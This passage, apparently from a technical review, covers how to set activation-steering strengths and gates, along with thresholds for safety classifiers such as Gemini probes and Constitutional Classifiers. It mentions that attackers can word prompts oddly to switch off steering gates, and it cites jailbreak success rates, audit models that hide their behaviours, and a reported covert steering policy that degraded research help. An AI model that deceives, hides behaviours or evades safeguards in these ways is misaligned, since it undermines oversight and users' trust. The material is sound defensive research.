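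*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) uses a scan of this kind to choose a layer. It steers at each layer with strengths from −1 to 1, picks the layer with the largest difference between the highest and lowest scores, and then sweeps the strength more finely at that layer. The method discards the result for any condition in which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks, so a failure at one setting doesn't rule out stronger ones.

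Some developers may prefer to keep searching upwards but allow a few failures before they stop. They should set this allowance as a distance in strength, because the distance covered by a fixed number of failures depends on the step size. In the example, a search that stops after two failures in a row finds the upper range when the steps are 1, since only a strength of 2 fails. With steps of 0.5, the strengths 1.5, 2 and 2.5 all fail, so the same search stops before reaching 3.

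Repeating a failed test reduces false stops, but the result depends on how the developer combines the two batches. The table assumes independent outputs and a failure rate limit of 10%. The middle column shows the chance of at least one false stop across eight strengths that each have a true failure rate of 5%. The last column shows the chance of accepting a strength whose true failure rate is 15%.

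| Rule | False stop over eight strengths | Bad strength accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 outputs, no repeat | 47% | 40% |
| After a failure, 20 more, stop if the combined rate is above 10% | 20% | 45% |
| After a failure, 20 more, stop only if the second batch also fails | 4.5% | 65% |
| 200 outputs, no repeat | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Requiring two failures nearly eliminates false stops, but it lets a bad strength pass on the second batch after failing the first. Combining the batches is a better compromise, and it takes few extra outputs because the developer runs the second batch only after a failure. The developer still needs larger samples to limit both false stops and bad strengths that pass.

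Confidence bounds show when there are too few outputs to decide. A strength passes if the upper 95% bound on its failure rate is below 10%, fails if the lower bound is above 10%, and otherwise needs more outputs. With 20 outputs, no strength can pass, because the upper bound is 14% even with no failures. A strength can pass with no failures in 29 outputs, or with at most 12 in 200. If its true failure rate is 5%, it would pass with 200 outputs about 80% of the time.

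Good measurement matters more when the search continues past a failure. Suppose strengths 5 to 8 all have a true failure rate of 15%. With 20 outputs each and the simple 10% rule, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%, and the developer may think they have found a second safe range. With 200 outputs each, the chance falls to about 10%. Before using a strength found beyond a failure, the developer should test it and its neighbours again on new prompts.

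Finally, the developer can declare a maximum strength before the search begins. This prevents an early stop after a disappointing result and gives the search a definite end. A reasonable maximum is a relative strength at which nearly all output has collapsed, since the levelling-off that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe makes another useful range unlikely at higher strengths. If the search fails, the developer can report that none of the strengths tested up to the maximum was acceptable, which is a narrower claim than that the vector does not work.

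### The cost of going too far

Drug trials involve a similar search, but too high a dose can injure a patient, so statisticians have developed methods that raise the dose only when earlier results show that it is safe. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies how to find the most effective of several drugs without giving an unsafe dose during the search.

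Their simpler algorithm assumes that side effects are proportional to the dose. Suppose the limit on a side-effect score is 10, and a starting dose of 1 produces an average score of 2, give or take 0.5. The side effect per unit of dose is then between 1.5 and 2.5, so doses up to 10 / 2.5 = 4 are safe and doses above 10 / 1.5 ≈ 6.7 are unsafe. The algorithm next tests a dose of 4, with enough repetitions to halve the score's margin of error to 0.25. If the average score is 8, the largest dose shown to be safe rises to about 4.8. With high probability, no patient receives an unsafe dose.

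The algorithm drops any drug whose best possible effect is below what another drug is sure to achieve at a safe dose, and it stops when one drug remains. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier methods for safe exploration had no stopping condition that guaranteed they had found the best option. A developer could use the same rule to choose between several refusal vectors, stopping when one is clearly better than the others can be.

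A second version of the algorithm drops the assumption of proportionality but still assumes that side effects always increase with steering strength. If the safe strengths were 0 to 1 and 3 to 4, it could never reach the upper range. A failure at 1.5 would imply that every higher strength is unsafe, and more data would only confirm where the lower range ends. The safety guarantee forces the algorithm to stop there, because it could find the upper range only by testing a strength that cannot be shown to be safe under its assumptions.

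Dose-finding trials have a related problem. Mozgunov and Jaki (2017), in *An information-theoretic approach for selecting arms in clinical trials*, explain that designs which assume toxicity rises with dose work well for a single cell-killing cancer drug, but are much less able to find the right dose when that assumption fails. The assumption is uncertain for drug combinations, different dosing schedules and drugs that target specific molecules.

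Mozgunov and Jaki propose a design that treats each dose separately. If the target rate of toxicity is t and the estimated rate at a dose is p, the basic form of their criterion is

distance = ½ × (t² / p + (1 − t)² / (1 − p) − 1)

With a target of 25%, an estimate of 20% gives a distance of 0.008 and an estimate of 40% gives 0.047, so the dose with the 20% estimate is the better candidate. A dose stays in consideration even if a lower one looked toxic. A developer choosing a steering strength would need a different criterion, because they want the strongest behaviour within a limit rather than a particular failure rate. But they could also judge each strength on its own results.

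Ethics can also limit a search. One version of the design assigns each new patient a dose at random, with better odds for doses near the target, which lowers the risk of choosing the wrong final dose. But in early trials, giving patients random doses from the whole range is often unethical, so the other version always assigns the dose that currently looks best.

The comparison with drug trials fails for most steering tests, because a degenerate answer to a stored prompt harms no one. A developer can run the same prompt at every strength, including strengths that are bound to fail, and this uses mainly compute. A trial usually can't give one patient every dose and treat the results as independent. Going too far in a trial may also injure a patient, while in an offline sweep it only wastes some outputs. The larger risk in a sweep is stopping early, which can leave a worse setting in use for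 months, much as stopping a trial early may mean a weaker treatment.

Testing a steering strength that makes an agent erratic can do real harm if the agent can send emails or delete files. Yap avoided this by giving the agent pre-recorded tool responses, which allowed tests at strengths where the model broke down completely. A developer who has no such simulation, or who adjusts the strength on live traffic, faces a situation closer to the drug trial. That developer has good reason to start low, raise the strength in small steps and stop at the first sign of trouble, even if that means missing a better setting.

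## Thresholds that decide when to intervene

Steering every input at the same strength also affects prompts that need no steering. Some researchers instead let the intervention depend on the activation. A cap acts only when the activation's component along the steering vector (its projection) crosses a limit, and it moves the activation only as far as that limit. A gate turns a fixed push on or off by comparing a score with a threshold. Other methods vary the strength with the input or over the course of the response.

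The table shows how invented examples of these rules change three activations. The steering vector has length one, and a higher projection means more of the desired behaviour.

| Rule | Projection of 2 becomes | Projection of 4.9 becomes | Projection of 7 becomes | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength of 3 | 5 | 7.9 | 10 | The strength |
| Cap at 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | The limit |
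| Gate: add 3 if below 5 | 5 | 7.9 | 7 | The threshold and the strength |
| Add 1.5 times the shortfall below 5 | 6.5 | 5.05 | 7 | The reference point and the multiplier |

The gate moves the middle activation past the one on the right, so a small difference near the threshold has a large effect. All four rules also need a vector, a layer and token positions.

### Activation capping

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a cap to keep a model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. They had open-weight models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and averaged the activations for each. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers in its usual role, minus the average over the characters it fully played. A high projection on this axis means the model is behaving as it does in its usual role.

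In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, projections stayed in the usual range when the user wanted help with code or writing. They fell when the user discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own awareness. A cap suits this pattern because it can leave the coding conversations nearly untouched. The update at each capped layer is

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection of the activation h on the axis v, and τ is the cap. Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. For a projection of 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the update adds 3v and the projection becomes 5. For a projection of 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. Although Lu and colleagues call τ a cap, it is a floor here. Replacing min with max gives a ceiling.

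Developers should scale v to length one before applying the formula, because the length of v changes the result. If v had length 2 and ⟨h,v⟩ were again 2, adding 3v would raise ⟨h,v⟩ by 12, to 14 instead of 5.

### Calibrating the cap

To find a typical range for each model, Lu and colleagues measured projections on 912,000 samples of the model answering questions as itself or in another identity. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as caps. The 25th percentile gave the best tradeoff between reducing harmful answers and preserving capability.

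Capping one layer at a time had little useful effect, so the experiments also tested capping several layers together. The best block was 8 layers in Qwen3 32B (46 to 53 of 64) and 16 layers in Llama 3.3 70B (56 to 71 of 80).

The 25th percentile was also close to the average projection of the model's ordinary answers, which Lu and colleagues see as support for the choice. One would expect that average to sit at a higher percentile, because answers in character should on average project lower than ordinary ones and they make up most of the data (1,200 for each character, but only 1,200 for the default assistant). Perhaps many answers stayed close to the usual role and a few fell far below it, or perhaps the percentiles count down from the assistant's end. A developer who copies this method should compare the cap with the model's own average projection and not rely on the number 25 alone.

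A cap near the average projection also acts often, not only in extreme cases. If ordinary projections are spread evenly around their average, the cap raises about half of them, mostly by small amounts.

### Harm and capability under the cap

The main safety test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. The best settings cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in relative terms, without lowering overall capability. Without a cap, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of about 26 to 35%. Without a jailbreak, at most 4.5% of answers to the same questions were harmful.

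The capability tests covered instruction-following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Some scores improved slightly under the cap. To choose a setting, Lu and colleagues added up the percentage changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. A developer with a firm requirement for, say, arithmetic would need a separate limit for that score.

Lu and colleagues do not describe testing the chosen setting on a separate set of jailbreaks. With 1,100 prompts, a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so luck in choosing the setting can't explain much of the result. A larger uncertainty is whether the cap works against jailbreaks that don't involve a persona.

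They also replayed several long conversations with the cap on. In one, Llama had come to endorse a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These replays are encouraging, but each is a single case, and the user's messages stayed the same even when the model's answers changed.

Position on the axis predicts harm only moderately well. Prompting Qwen to play an angel or a demon moved it about equally far from its usual role, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. A cap therefore also restricts harmless role-play.

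In the refusal example, setting a floor on projections onto the refusal vector would cause over-refusal, because harmless requests should have low projections and the floor would raise them all. A floor works for a quality that every answer should have, such as honesty. For refusal, the developer needs another way to decide which requests are harmful.

### Steering only the tokens that look dishonest

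*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares uniform steering with two targeted methods. The researchers collected honest and dishonest answers to 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake and a user asked about it. A logistic regression classifier trained on the activations provided both the steering direction and a boundary, m, between the two kinds of answer. The targeted methods change only tokens with a projection ρ below m:

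- Steering to a target moves ρ to a fixed point, μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of honest answers.
- Mirror steering adds 2α(m − ρ), so tokens further below the boundary get a larger push.

Suppose the boundary m is 4 and the target is 10. Steering to the target moves projections of 1 and 3.9 to 10. Mirror steering with α = 1 moves them to 7 and 4.1, the same distances above the boundary as they were below it.

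For each method, the researchers chose the setting with the highest honesty score among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an honest, unsteered model. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first column comes from scenarios where the system prompt told the model to hide its mistakes. MASK is a public benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure.

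| Method | Honesty score (0–100) | Honest answers on MASK | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Uniform steering | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Steering to a target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

MASK is the better test of honesty because it was not used to choose the settings. All three methods improved MASK scores substantially, and the targeted methods were not consistently better than uniform steering. The clearest advantage over uniform steering is in the last column, where mirror steering lost about 3 points of MMLU accuracy and uniform steering lost about 13.

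Steering to a target lost even more, about 16 points. According to the paper, many neutral tokens in Llama, such as those in exam questions, fall below the honesty boundary, so the method moves them all the way to the target although they need no correction. Mirror steering does less damage because it gives neutral tokens just below the boundary only a small push. The classifier's training data contained honest and dishonest answers but no neutral text, so it gave no information about where neutral text should lie.

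In Qwen3.6 27B, uniform steering scored 80 for honesty, compared with 66 for the target method and 54 for mirror steering, at nearly equal coherence. Targeting can therefore weaken the intended effect.

In both models, the best α for honesty was the largest value tested, 36 for the target method and 4 for mirror steering, so higher values may work better. A target 36 standard deviations above the honest mean is far from any honest answer in the data. It is less extreme for single tokens, because σ measures the spread of averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do.

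### Longer conversations and hidden behaviours

In the study's honesty conversations, where uniform steering caused the most repetition, models under mirror steering repeated sentences and phrases about as much as an honest, unsteered model. Steering to a target caused more repetition than mirror steering but less than uniform steering. In the compassion conversations, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform steering and stayed stable under mirror steering. These results are the study's best evidence for intervening selectively, because the same push on every token adds up over a long conversation.

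AuditBench gives less direct evidence. Its models have hidden behaviours that they don't disclose when asked, and an investigating agent tries to discover them. With the targeted methods as a tool, the agent found about 83 to 91% of the behaviours. It found 42 to 44% without steering and 35 to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. But the new tool also used a vector built from new data, and the researchers didn't test uniform steering with that vector, so the improvement could come largely from the vector.

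The researchers also steered the impostors in Among Us, a social deduction game where impostors win by lying. The honest players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with mirror steering. The researchers left out uniform steering so that they could attribute the change to honesty rather than weaker play. But the target method had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of its larger effect may still come from weaker play.

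A boundary can remain useful after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice lowered its MASK score to 46.2%. The original model's vector and boundary raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with mirror steering. They only partly reduced the share of misaligned answers to other questions, from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively.

### Strength from a detector

The honesty boundary failed on neutral text because its training data contained none. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating the decision about when to steer from the choice of direction. The method uses three sets of examples: text with the unwanted behaviour, text with the desired behaviour, and control text that steering should leave alone. The first two sets define the steering. A classifier at each layer learns to distinguish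 the unwanted text from the control text, and its output sets the steering strength for each token.

For a method that adds a vector, the update becomes

h ← h + gλv

where g is the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the token belongs with the unwanted text, and λ is a global strength. With λ = 2, a token with g = 0.9 gets a push of 1.8v and one with g = 0.05 gets 0.1v. If steering at an early layer has already corrected the activation, classifiers at later layers give a lower g and push less.

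The desired and control sets can be the same when the aim is general, such as non-toxic text, but they have to differ for refusal. The desired examples would be refusals, and the control examples would be ordinary answers to harmless requests, some of which sound alarming.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the detector on only 32 toxic and 32 control sentences. In Qwen2.5 7B, the toxicity score was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with the additive vector alone and 9.8% when the detector scaled the vector, with MMLU accuracy at about 73% in both steered cases. An earlier method that only switches steering on or off reached 11.1% in this model, close to the scaled version, but 14.1% in Gemma 2 2B, where the scaled version reached 3.5%. The detector improved the tradeoff, but for every method the researchers still had to sweep the steering strength λ and take the lowest toxicity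 among settings that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3%.

In an example that used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content, a detector improved the timing of the intervention but not its quality. Given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, the uniformly steered model began to write about computer code, while the model with the detector continued the story. Given a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the model with the detector avoided bananas but wrote that the monkey lived in a text file, even though the examples of desired behaviour had been polite refusals.

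### Strength from distance to known data

A developer can also set the strength by comparing each activation with examples of the target behaviour. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest strength that keeps the steered activation within the distance that contains 95% of these examples. It measures distance in units of the data's spread, so a given step counts for more in a direction where the examples hardly vary.

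In one dimension, suppose the target examples average 10 and 95% of them lie between 6 and 14. An activation at 3 then gets a push of 11, to the far edge of that range. An activation at 12 already looks like the target behaviour, but still gets a push of 2. In more dimensions, moving an activation along the steering vector may never bring it into the examples' normal range. The method then uses the strength that brings the activation closest to the examples.

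Vogels and colleagues tested their adaptive method on six models with the same settings. In written answers, it had the best average rank for changing the behaviour, with slightly higher perplexity than fixed steering. However, the fixed methods used strengths of only 1 and 1.5, without searching for the best strength for each model. Even so, a fixed strength of 1 did better than the adaptive method on the refusal test in three of the six models. The adaptive method therefore works well without a sweep, but the comparison does not show that it would beat a fixed strength chosen by a sweep.

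Staying within the normal range doesn't guarantee a good result either. In Qwen2.5 7B, this method cut the proportion of correct MMLU answers by 49%, while fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 raised it slightly.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, start from the observation that activations at a given layer have nearly equal lengths. They treat them as points on a sphere and rotate them towards desired examples and away from undesired ones. Two factors control how far each activation turns. The first compares the activation with the average contrast between the two sets:

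s = 1 / (1 + e^(2κc))

Here c is the cosine between the activation and the desired direction, and κ sets how sharply the strength s responds to c. With κ = 5, a cosine of −0.2 gives s = 0.88 and a cosine of 0.2 gives s = 0.12. An activation that already points the right way therefore turns much less.

The second factor is a gate based on how familiar the prompt is. The method scores how well the examples cover the region around the prompt's activation, then finds the prompt's percentile, r, among familiar reference prompts, where a higher r means less familiar. The gate is

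g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

where p is the percentile at which the gate starts to close. If p is 0.9, a prompt at the 80th percentile gets full steering, one at the 95th gets half, and one less familiar than every reference prompt gets none. The method computes g once, at the end of the prompt, and keeps it for the whole answer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dalili and colleagues' method raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 43.0% to 68.1%. Simple vector addition reached 61.0%. Truthfulness rose from 45.1% to 82.8% with their method, while informativeness fell from 97.6% to 84.9%. With the gate, accuracy on maths and general knowledge stayed close to the unsteered level.

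Most of that protection seems to come from the gate rather than the geometry. Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate from distances to the nearest undesired examples and added it to four steering methods, including vector addition. With this gate, all four methods kept their maths and knowledge scores close to normal but lost 1.8 to 4.5 points on the truthfulness measure. A maths problem is easy to distinguish from the trivia-like questions that supplied the steering examples, but it is harder for any gate to distinguish a question about killing a frozen process from a request for malware.

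### Steering only the start of an answer

Another way to limit steering is to stop after a few tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, call this prefix steering. They steer the final token of the prompt and sometimes the next few tokens, then let the model continue without steering. Across four models and five tasks, steering even one token often kept much of the behavioural effect of steering throughout generation and preserved general capabilities better. The tradeoff between behavioural effect and capabilities was also competitive with that of prompting and of methods that adapt the steering strength.

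Steering can affect the output even after it stops, because later tokens take in information from earlier ones through attention. Steering a token changes its key, which affects how much attention it gets, and its value, which is the information it passes on. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, the right change to one existing token gives exactly the same output from an attention head as adding a word to the prompt. The proof covers one head at one layer, with everything else held fixed, so it makes the comparison with prompting plausible but does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

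Brief steering suits refusal, which often depends on an answer's opening words. It also worked for the format of a final answer that followed long reasoning, well after steering had stopped. It is less clearly suited to persona drift, which develops over many turns. But Lu and colleagues found that the model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mainly on the latest user message. Steering briefly at the start of each reply may therefore be enough, although neither study tested this.

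Some effects weaken when steering covers fewer tokens. In the honesty study, uniform steering of Llama scored 75 when it covered the prompt and the answer, but 38 when it covered the answer alone. Prefix steering also leaves most of the prompt unsteered. A developer still has to choose how many tokens to steer and how strongly. Zhu and Zhu find that these choices interact, since steering one token more strongly can approximate steering several tokens more weakly.

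### Do adaptive methods remove the tuning problem?

Some evidence suggests that adaptive methods need less tuning. Vogels and colleagues used the same settings for six models, and in the honesty study, the targeted methods worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than uniform steering. But each method still depends on example data and numbers that someone has to set.

| Method | Example data | Main settings still to choose |
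|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | Answers in and out of the usual role | Percentile, block of layers |
| Target and mirror steering | Honest and dishonest answers | α, layer |
| Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering | Unwanted, desired and control text | Global strength, minimum detector accuracy for a layer |
| In-Distribution Steering | Prompts with and without the behaviour | Distance limit, share of variation to keep, minimum accuracy score for a layer |
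| Riemannian steering | Desired and undesired examples, familiar prompts | Overall strength, κ, p, layer, several numerical settings |
| Prefix steering | Whatever the steering vector needs | Number of tokens, strength, layer |

A detector can miss the cases that matter. In the earlier invented table for the refusal example, a strength of 3 raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 94% and over-refusal from 3% to 9%. Suppose a gate applies that strength to 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. The model then refuses 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 60 = 90.6% of harmful requests, and over-refusal is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.3%. The gate removes nearly all the added over-refusal and loses 3.4 points of correct refusals. That is worthwhile if the missed requests resemble the others, but they may not, because a request disguised by a jailbreak is more likely both to escape the detector and to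 get a harmful answer. Even a small error rate can affect many requests in a busy service.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that a poor detector is relatively harmless, because with a random classifier their method reduces to ordinary steering. This is true if an uninformative detector outputs about 0.5 for every token, because the method then steers every token at half strength. But if a detector confidently misclassifies a new kind of toxic text, it outputs a value near zero, and the method barely steers that text.

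Dalili and colleagues' gate switches steering off for unfamiliar inputs, which protects maths scores but could also leave a strangely worded attack unsteered. In-Distribution Steering may instead strongly steer an activation far from its examples. Switching steering off returns a model with its own safety training to its ordinary behaviour, but if steering is the main safeguard, an attacker can try to write prompts unfamiliar enough to switch it off.

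A percentile threshold depends on the mix of calibration data. Suppose a model's ordinary answers have projections around 10 and its role-played answers around 4, both with a standard deviation of 2. If 90% of the calibration data is role-play, the 25th percentile is about 2.8. If 90% is ordinary answers, it is about 8.1. A cap at the 25th percentile would hardly ever affect ordinary answers in the first case, but would affect nearly a fifth of them in the second.

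A limit calibrated on the wrong data can fail badly, as a comparison by Vogels and colleagues shows. One of their baselines, MERA, raises any projection below a limit to that limit, so it is mathematically a form of activation capping. They calibrated the limit on a dataset of spam text messages and used it for every task. On the open-ended refusal test in Llama 3.1 8B, none of MERA's steered answers showed the intended behaviour, and perplexity was 27.5, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. Vogels and colleagues attribute the failure to MERA moving activations too far. The result is stronger evidence against the borrowed limit than against capping, since the cap that Lu and colleagues calibrated on relevant data preserved capability.

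In the refusal example, the developer should therefore test the gate separately from the push. They can record how often steering switches on, and how strong it is, for each type of request, including harmless requests that sound alarming, known jailbreaks, and unfamiliar formats such as other languages or code. If the model complies with a harmful request, the developer can use this record to tell whether the gate failed to act or the push was too weak. They need to search for a new strength only if the push was too weak.

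## Setting and keeping thresholds in deployed systems

Google and Anthropic have described how they set thresholds for safety classifiers on commercial models. These classifiers decide whether to flag or block a request, not how strongly to steer. Several are activation probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, much as a steering gate does. Their error rates therefore give developers some idea of how accurate a steering gate could be.

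### Probes in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini, but the error rates below come from research tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from live use.

For each probe, they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation prompts. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. Because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, the rule can allow many false flags for each extra attack caught, despite the higher weight on false positives in ordinary traffic. If 100 requests in a million are attacks, one percentage point of these false positives is about 10,000 requests,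 while ten points of missed attacks is only 10 requests. Both add the same amount to the weighted average, so at that base rate the rule allows about 1,000 false flags to catch one more attack.

The validation prompts were short. The researchers then tested the probes on long prompts too, and the ordinary ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
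|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a very long prompt dilutes the signal from a short passage. Using the highest token score avoids this, but a longer prompt is more likely to produce a high score by accident. One probe that used the highest score flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones. The selected probe takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which worked at both lengths without any long prompts in its training data.

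A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a Gemini classifier, because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues combined the two by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper threshold are flagged, and Gemini decides the rest. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

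### Classifiers in Claude

Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To set thresholds for the first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers tried many combinations for an input classifier and an output classifier. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while false positives stayed within fixed limits. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the chosen system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

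*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

The researchers ran this system as a shadow deployment in December 2025, which scored real traffic without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in a million. The system added 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers did. Some of the flags may have been correct, so false positives were at most 0.05% of traffic.

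A threshold set on public data can produce a different refusal rate in production. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Developers therefore also need to measure the refusal rate on live traffic.

### Reports of steering live traffic

The evidence that any developer has used steering as a safeguard on live traffic is second-hand. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had withdrawn a policy that covertly limited the use of its new model, Claude Fable 5, for AI research. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that it would make these safeguards visible and had "made the wrong trade-off". The withdrawal is well supported, but the claim about steering vectors rests on a much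 weaker source, a personal blog post titled *Fable 5's Silent Sabotage* (2026), which says that the model's system card described them as the means.

The public had talked to a steered Claude before, but Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* page describes that release as a 24-hour research demo, not a safety control.

If a safeguard steers a model covertly, its false positives are hard to count. Users can complain about a mistaken refusal but may not notice a slightly worse answer. A developer who steers live traffic therefore can't rely on complaints to learn that the threshold is too low.

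### Error costs and base rates

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If a classifier detects 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 0.01% instead, it produces about 100 false flags, and nearly half of its flags are correct.

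Raising a classifier's threshold lowers its false-positive rate but usually makes it miss more harmful requests. A better classifier could lower the false-positive rate without missing more. The table shows three thresholds for one invented classifier.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Added false flags per added catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 100 | |
| Middle | 90 | 1,000 | 45 |
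| Low | 98 | 10,000 | 1,125 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 20 more harmful requests and adds 900 false flags, or 45 for each extra catch. Lowering it another step adds 1,125 false flags for each extra catch. The developer should keep lowering the threshold as long as the benefit of one more catch outweighs the harm of the false flags that come with it. Both the benefit and the harm depend on what the system does with a flagged request.

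Suppose the developer in the refusal example would accept up to 30 wrongful blocks to block one harmful request. The high threshold is then right for blocking, because moving to the middle one would add 45 wrongful blocks for each additional harmful request blocked.

Steering does less damage to a harmless request than blocking does. At a strength of 3 in the earlier invented sweep, added refusals and incoherent text together spoil about one harmless answer in ten. Steering is also slightly less effective on harmful requests, raising refusals by 34 points, while blocking would raise them by 40. One correctly steered request is therefore worth about 25 wrongful blocks, or 250 wrongly steered requests. Because 250 is between 45 and 1,125, the middle threshold is right for steering.

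Logging doesn't stop a harmful request, but it lets staff investigate later. If logging a harmful request is a quarter as valuable as blocking it, and a false entry does a two-hundredth of the harm of a wrongful block, one correct entry justifies up to 1,500 false ones, so the low threshold is right for logging. The developer could use all three thresholds with the same classifier if the reviewers can handle 10,000 entries.

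The right threshold also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1,000 requests in a million were harmful instead of 100, moving from the high to the middle threshold would add only 4.5 false flags for each additional harmful request caught, and the middle threshold would be the right one for blocking.

### Acceptance tests on fresh data

After choosing a threshold or a steering strength, the developer should test it on new data, because the selection favours settings that did well on the calibration set by luck. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. On the test prompts, the weighted error of this version was typically only 0.003 lower than that of the median version, whereas switching from the simplest design to the best one lowered the error by 0.039. The validation and test prompts did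 not overlap, with coding requests in one set and non-coding requests in the other.

In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining two classifiers on the same test set they used to report the result. This makes the result optimistic, but probably only slightly, because equal weights did nearly as well for their best combination.

A test with no failures still leaves room for a nonzero failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

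p ≈ 3 / n

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% with the same confidence takes 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test, and only if the trials are independent. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts make 3,000 trials, but if the answers to a prompt tend to fail together, they provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, for which the bound is 1%. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's production system. This is good evidence that such vulnerabilities are hard to find, but one in 198,000 isn't a failure rate, because someone who finds a vulnerability can use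 it repeatedly.

When harmful requests are rare, a random sample of traffic contains too few of them to measure how many the classifier misses. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, a sample of 3,000 contains 0.3 harmful requests on average. The developer therefore needs a separate set of harmful requests, and a small set gives an imprecise estimate. If the classifier detects 90 out of 100, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 82% to 95%.

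### FaithSteer-BENCH: one strength, three gates

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply acceptance testing to steering. They choose a strength once for each method and model, then test whether it still works when the prompts change. The benchmark covers six open-weight models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, and the main results are for four of them.

The four methods differ in how they build the steering vector. One takes the difference between the averages of the two kinds of activation, and another uses a linear classifier trained to separate them. The other two use principal components, which are the directions along which the data vary most. Each vector targets one of eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy. All the tests are multiple choice, and the main score is the average probability that the model gives to the target answer.

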